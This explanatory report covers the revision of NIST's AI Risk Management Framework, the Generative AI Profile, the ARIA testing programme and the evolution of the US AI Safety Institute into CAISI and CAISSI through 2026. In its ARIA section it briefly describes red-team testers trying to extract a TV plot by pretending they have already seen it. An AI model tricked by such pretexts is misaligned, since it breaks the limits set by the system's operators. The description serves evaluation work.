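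President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to build the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. The department published guidelines in April 2024 that follow the framework's four functions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The AI Action Plan and the revision

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. One of its instructions, as NIST restates it, was to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The administration put this under the heading of free speech and American values, and said that AI the government buys should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas".

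None of the three terms appears in the framework's executive summary, although words such as "equitable" and "sustainability" do. The passages most likely to change are later in the framework or in its companion profile.

| Passage | Content | Connection to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3 | Organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks | Direct |
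| Govern 3.1 | A diverse team informs decisions, with demographics as one kind of diversity | Same subject |
| Map 1.2 | The people who establish a system's context reflect demographic diversity and broad expertise | Same subject |
| Section on fairness | Fairness includes concerns for equality and equity | One shared word |
| Measure 2.12 | The organisation assesses the environmental impact of training and managing models | Environment, but not specifically climate |
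| Generative AI Profile, on information integrity | Generative AI could support large misinformation campaigns | Direct, but in a separate document |

Read literally, the instruction could require only small changes. NIST could reword Govern 3 and leave Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, as it is, because the instruction does not mention bias. A broader reading could require changes to the fairness characteristic itself. NIST would also have to cut carefully, because Govern 3 has a second subcategory, on who is responsible for overseeing a system, that is unrelated to workforce diversity.

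Supporters of the instruction can argue that a voluntary document still influences companies, especially when a state writes it into law. If NIST treats misinformation as a risk to manage, developers may feel pressure to suppress lawful opinions. A sceptic may also fairly ask why technical guidance covers the make-up of a workforce, since that is not a property of an AI system and NIST has not measured whether demographically diverse teams produce safer systems.

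NIST originally gave a practical reason for the diversity passages, arguing that people with different backgrounds bring out assumptions about a system that a more uniform team would leave unstated. A team with no disabled members, for example, might never ask whether a video interview tool works for applicants with a speech impairment. Removing "misinformation" also has a drawback, because the word covers ordinary product failures, such as a chatbot that gives a false drug dose, as well as disputed political claims. Such edits also weaken the framework's standing. NIST spent 18 months building agreement on the text, and companies may invest less in following it if they expect each new president to change it.

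The case for change is strongest for Govern 3, which NIST could rewrite to ask for relevant experience and expertise while keeping most of its practical value. The case for removing the word "misinformation" is the weakest, because misinformation would still be a problem if NIST deleted the word.

NIST described the framework as "being revised" in June 2026, and its resource centre still had a similar notice in August. Neither notice gives a publication date or indicates whether the public will see a draft first.

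The vocabulary around the framework changed on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that SI has the same legal definition as AI had, and that old rules and contracts are exempt. In NIST's publications, therefore, "SI" does not imply a system more capable than people. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

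NIST has applied the order unevenly. Its laboratory now has an "SI Program", but the program's web page still gives a contact address for the "NIST AI RMF Team". NIST has also started to renumber related work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft, updates the series formerly numbered NIST AI 100-2 under the new number SP 2400-102. The AI RMF, NIST AI 100-1, does not yet seem to have a new number or name.

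### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has continued to build on version 1.0 while revising it. On April 7, 2026, it released a two-page plan for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose that the profile help operators choose risk management practices and then state their requirements clearly to developers and suppliers.

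Infrastructure operators run old equipment spread over large areas, and a wrong output from an AI system can damage machinery or cut off a town's water. Sheh and Stanley therefore emphasise predictable behaviour, resistance to attack, and safe failure. One of their examples is a plant monitor that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers verified it. If engineers had tested such a monitor only at water temperatures between 5 and 30°C, it should alert a person at 38°C, because nobody knows how reliable it is at that temperature.

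This is more specific than anything in the 72 subcategories, and it partly answers the complaint that the framework is too general. Sheh and Stanley also ask for "measurable steps", but do not propose any limits yet. They say the profile will address the framework's trustworthiness characteristics, but do not name bias, fairness or privacy. They invite operators, suppliers and regulators to contribute through seminars, working sessions and comments, much as NIST did for the original framework. They give no date for a first draft.

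## How did the framework feed into the US AI Safety Institute, and where did its authors go?

In November 2023, nine months after NIST released the AI RMF, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and housed it at NIST. Elham Tabassi became its chief technology officer, while Reva Schwartz started a separate NIST program to test AI applications with real users. Both had left the agency by May 2025. The institute still exists under its third name, but it has no permanent director.

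### An executive order and a new institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, giving NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. By the same deadline, NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

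Some of this voluntary guidance was meant to support a binding rule. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), companies developing the most powerful models had to report their red-team test results to the government, and those tests were to be based on NIST's guidelines. The rule initially applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The Commerce Department set up the AISI to help carry out the duties Biden had assigned in the order, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on November 1. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, companies no longer had to report their tests, but the institute stayed open because the order had not created it.

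NIST was the natural host because it already had much of what the institute would need. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her October 2023 testimony to two House subcommittees, Tabassi said that NIST had tested fingerprint systems since the 1960s and had built Dioptra, a public testbed for studying attacks on machine-learning models. In June 2023, NIST also opened a working group on generative AI, which attracted about 1,000 participants. NIST was therefore already preparing a generative AI profile when Biden ordered one.

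The AI RMF also gave NIST a reason to want such an institute. NIST had told organisations to measure risks that it admitted nobody could yet measure well, and an institute that tested models could develop the missing methods. Companies knew the agency from 18 months of workshops and comments, and were probably more willing to show an unreleased model to NIST than to a regulator that could fine them for what it found.

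Under the AI RMF, an organisation tests its own system and judges the results, whereas at the AISI government staff tested the models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. Companies took part voluntarily, and the institute had no power to block a release.

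By October 2024 the institute had also published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models and asked for comments on AI models used in chemistry and biology. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists both among the results of the order's first year. NIST continued its practice of open consultation through the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It invited organisations to join in November 2023, and more than 200 had joined by February 2024.

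### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, on July 26, 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. NIST lists eight authors: Chloe Autio, Jesse Dunietz, Patrick Hall, Shomik Jain, Kamie Roberts, Schwartz, Martin Stanley and Tabassi. They describe twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
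| Confabulation | Confident but false statements |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing needed to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, or outputs that are too alike |
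| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
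| Value chain and component integration | Data or software from third parties that nobody has properly checked |

NIST included only risks it saw existing evidence for, and left out speculative risks from future systems. Some of that evidence is now out of date. In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give such people significant help.

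NIST put the number of suggested actions at just over 200 when it released the final profile. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) gives a figure of over 400, which matches NIST's April 2024 draft and probably comes from it. Most of the actions concern governance, testing before release, tracing the origin of content, and disclosing incidents, because the working group concentrated on those subjects.

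Confabulation is a good example of how the profile works. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, so it can produce a sentence that is likely but false. Most people call this "hallucination", but NIST notes an objection that the word makes software sound human. "Confabulation" has much the same problem, since it is a term from psychiatry. One of NIST's examples is a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

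Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that writes such summaries. NIST suggests setting a minimum performance standard before deciding whether to deploy it (Govern 1.3). NIST also advises against judging the tool from a few anecdotes, and suggests checking the sources it cites before and after deployment (Measure 2.5). The hospital compares 400 summaries with the original records and finds a false statement about medication in eight of them, or 2%. At 150 summaries a day, it should expect about three such errors daily. The profile offers a sensible way to measure the error rate, but like the AI RMF, it leaves the hospital to decide whether 2% is too high.

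### ARIA: testing AI with real users

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) on May 28, 2024, with Schwartz in charge. She wanted to find out what happens when people use AI in realistic settings, which laboratory tests of a model cannot reveal. NIST presented ARIA as a way to put the framework's Measure function into practice, and expected its results to support the AISI's testing.

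ARIA has three levels of testing. In one scenario from the pilot, TV Spoilers, an application has to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In model testing, evaluators use prepared questions to check whether the application can do this. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to extract the ending, perhaps by pretending they have already seen it. In field testing, people use the application as they normally would, and it might reveal the ending to someone who only wanted to know which character was which.

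The pilot's two other scenarios, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, covered dietary advice and travel information. Five organisations submitted seven applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the November 2025 pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how the team labelled the recorded dialogues and gave the testers questionnaires. The team then combined the results in "measurement trees", in which each score summarises the more detailed scores below it.

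How an evaluator combines the scores can change the result. If an application had risk scores of 1, 2 and 6 out of 10 at the three levels, the average would be 3, but an evaluator who cared most about the worst case would report 6. A tree at least lets a reader trace the final number back to the tests behind it.

The pilot mainly produced a method. NIST took outside applications through the whole process, but seven applications from five volunteers are far too few to support general conclusions about AI products. The three scenarios also had fairly low stakes. A bad meal plan can hurt someone with an allergy, but none of the scenarios resembles a decision about a job or a loan. The report has eight authors, including Hall and Kristen Greene, who had both worked on SP 1270. Schwartz had left NIST by then and is not an author.

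### Tabassi and Schwartz after NIST

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Tabassi the AISI's chief technology officer in February 2024 and Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, its director. Tabassi was to lead the institute's technical programs, including its evaluations of large language models. She was already NIST's chief AI adviser, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, though her later biographies might suggest that she took that post after her job at the institute.

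The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, announced on January 30, 2025 that Tabassi would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. She started on March 10. In the announcement (Brookings, 2025), she said she wanted to combine technical expertise with "strategic foresight" and support research on frameworks for governing AI. She had argued something similar at NIST, where she described the institute's task as creating the science, practice and policy of AI safety together. Her statement in the announcement is too general to show what she thinks of the changes to her framework or the institute.

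Schwartz probably left NIST in the first months of 2025. The programme for *Real World Matters*, her talk on ARIA on December 15, 2024, still describes her as a NIST research scientist. By May 2025 she was at Civitaas Insights, a company she co-founded that develops ways to evaluate AI in use.

Her views since then are much better documented. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks mostly measure "first-order" effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive. They miss "second-order" effects, the longer-term consequences of people using AI, such as changes in how they work. Typical benchmarks test a model on one fixed question at a time, so they cannot show how users rephrase questions, whether they check the answers, or what they do next.

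The logistics company from the earlier example could test its résumé tool on old applications and get an acceptable ratio of pass rates. But it would have to watch recruiters at work to learn whether they override a bad score or stop reading after they see it. In the March 2026 interview *Beyond the Benchmark*, Schwartz gives over-reliance as an example of a risk that tests of a model's outputs miss.

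*Reality Check* proposes something close to ARIA on a larger scale. Hundreds or thousands of people would use a system over days or weeks under partly controlled conditions, while red teams looked for failures. The paper acknowledges that such tests cost more than benchmarks, that no infrastructure for them exists, and that even thousands of participants would not automatically reveal effects on democracy or the economy. Its co-authors include Hall and Jain, who had worked with Schwartz on the Generative AI Profile.

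Schwartz has since tried to build that infrastructure. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. They call the variety in how people use AI "user entropy", and argue that evaluators should measure it instead of treating it as noise. FRAME would run trials with large online panels in a "testing sandbox", and a "metrics hub" would turn the results into indicators of how useful a system is and how much extra work it causes. As an example of what benchmarks miss, they cite a workplace study in which generative AI made work more intense and fragmented instead of saving time.

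The argument is persuasive for a company deciding whether to buy an AI tool. It is weaker for the dangers that the AISI was testing for. A field trial with ordinary users would reveal little about whether a model can help an expert attacker, and nobody should run a realistic trial of building a biological weapon. (Schwartz and Waters propose harmless substitute tasks for high-stakes risks, but then the evaluator has to show that the substitute resembles the real thing.)

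Speed is another problem. NIST published the pilot report almost 18 months after launching ARIA, and developers release new models much faster than that. FRAME is meant to be quicker because many organisations would share one testing facility. However, the 2026 paper is mainly a plan, so it is too early to tell whether this works.

### From the AISI to CAISSI

Kelly left the institute in February 2025, soon after Trump revoked Biden's order. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the new administration's plans for the AISI were unclear at the time. Later that month, news reports suggested that NIST would dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, which could have severely weakened the institute. NIST dismissed about 70 in early March. It lost more staff during the year, and a former Homeland Security official told Cybersecurity Dive that the loss of expertise in its cybersecurity divisions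 would damage guidance that industry relied on.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept its voluntary testing and its focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but also told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. That September, CAISI published an evaluation finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American models in performance, cost and security.

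The consortium changed more in its stated aims. In March 2025, NIST sent members new terms that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added the goal of reducing "ideological bias". NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and says the members now work on AI innovation and adoption, in six task groups on different parts of measurement and evaluation. Measurement was always part of the AI RMF, so some of the technical work may be much the same.

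By June 2026, CAISI had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, and had renegotiated its earlier ones, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An executive order gave NIST and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" (Defense One, 2026).

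The administration hired Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April 2026 and fired Burns within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) found no public explanation for the resignation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

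After Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" (SI), CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its official role as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial SI systems and for joint research on them.

It is less clear who directs the centre in practice. In October, the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce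 Department. In November, two former officials said that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. It could use the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But the critics' concern is hard to dismiss while CAISI keeps its test results private. It had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance, including the November draft on evaluating uplift, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST.

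On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, had chaired one of the two subcommittees that heard Tabassi testify in October 2023, before the institute existed.
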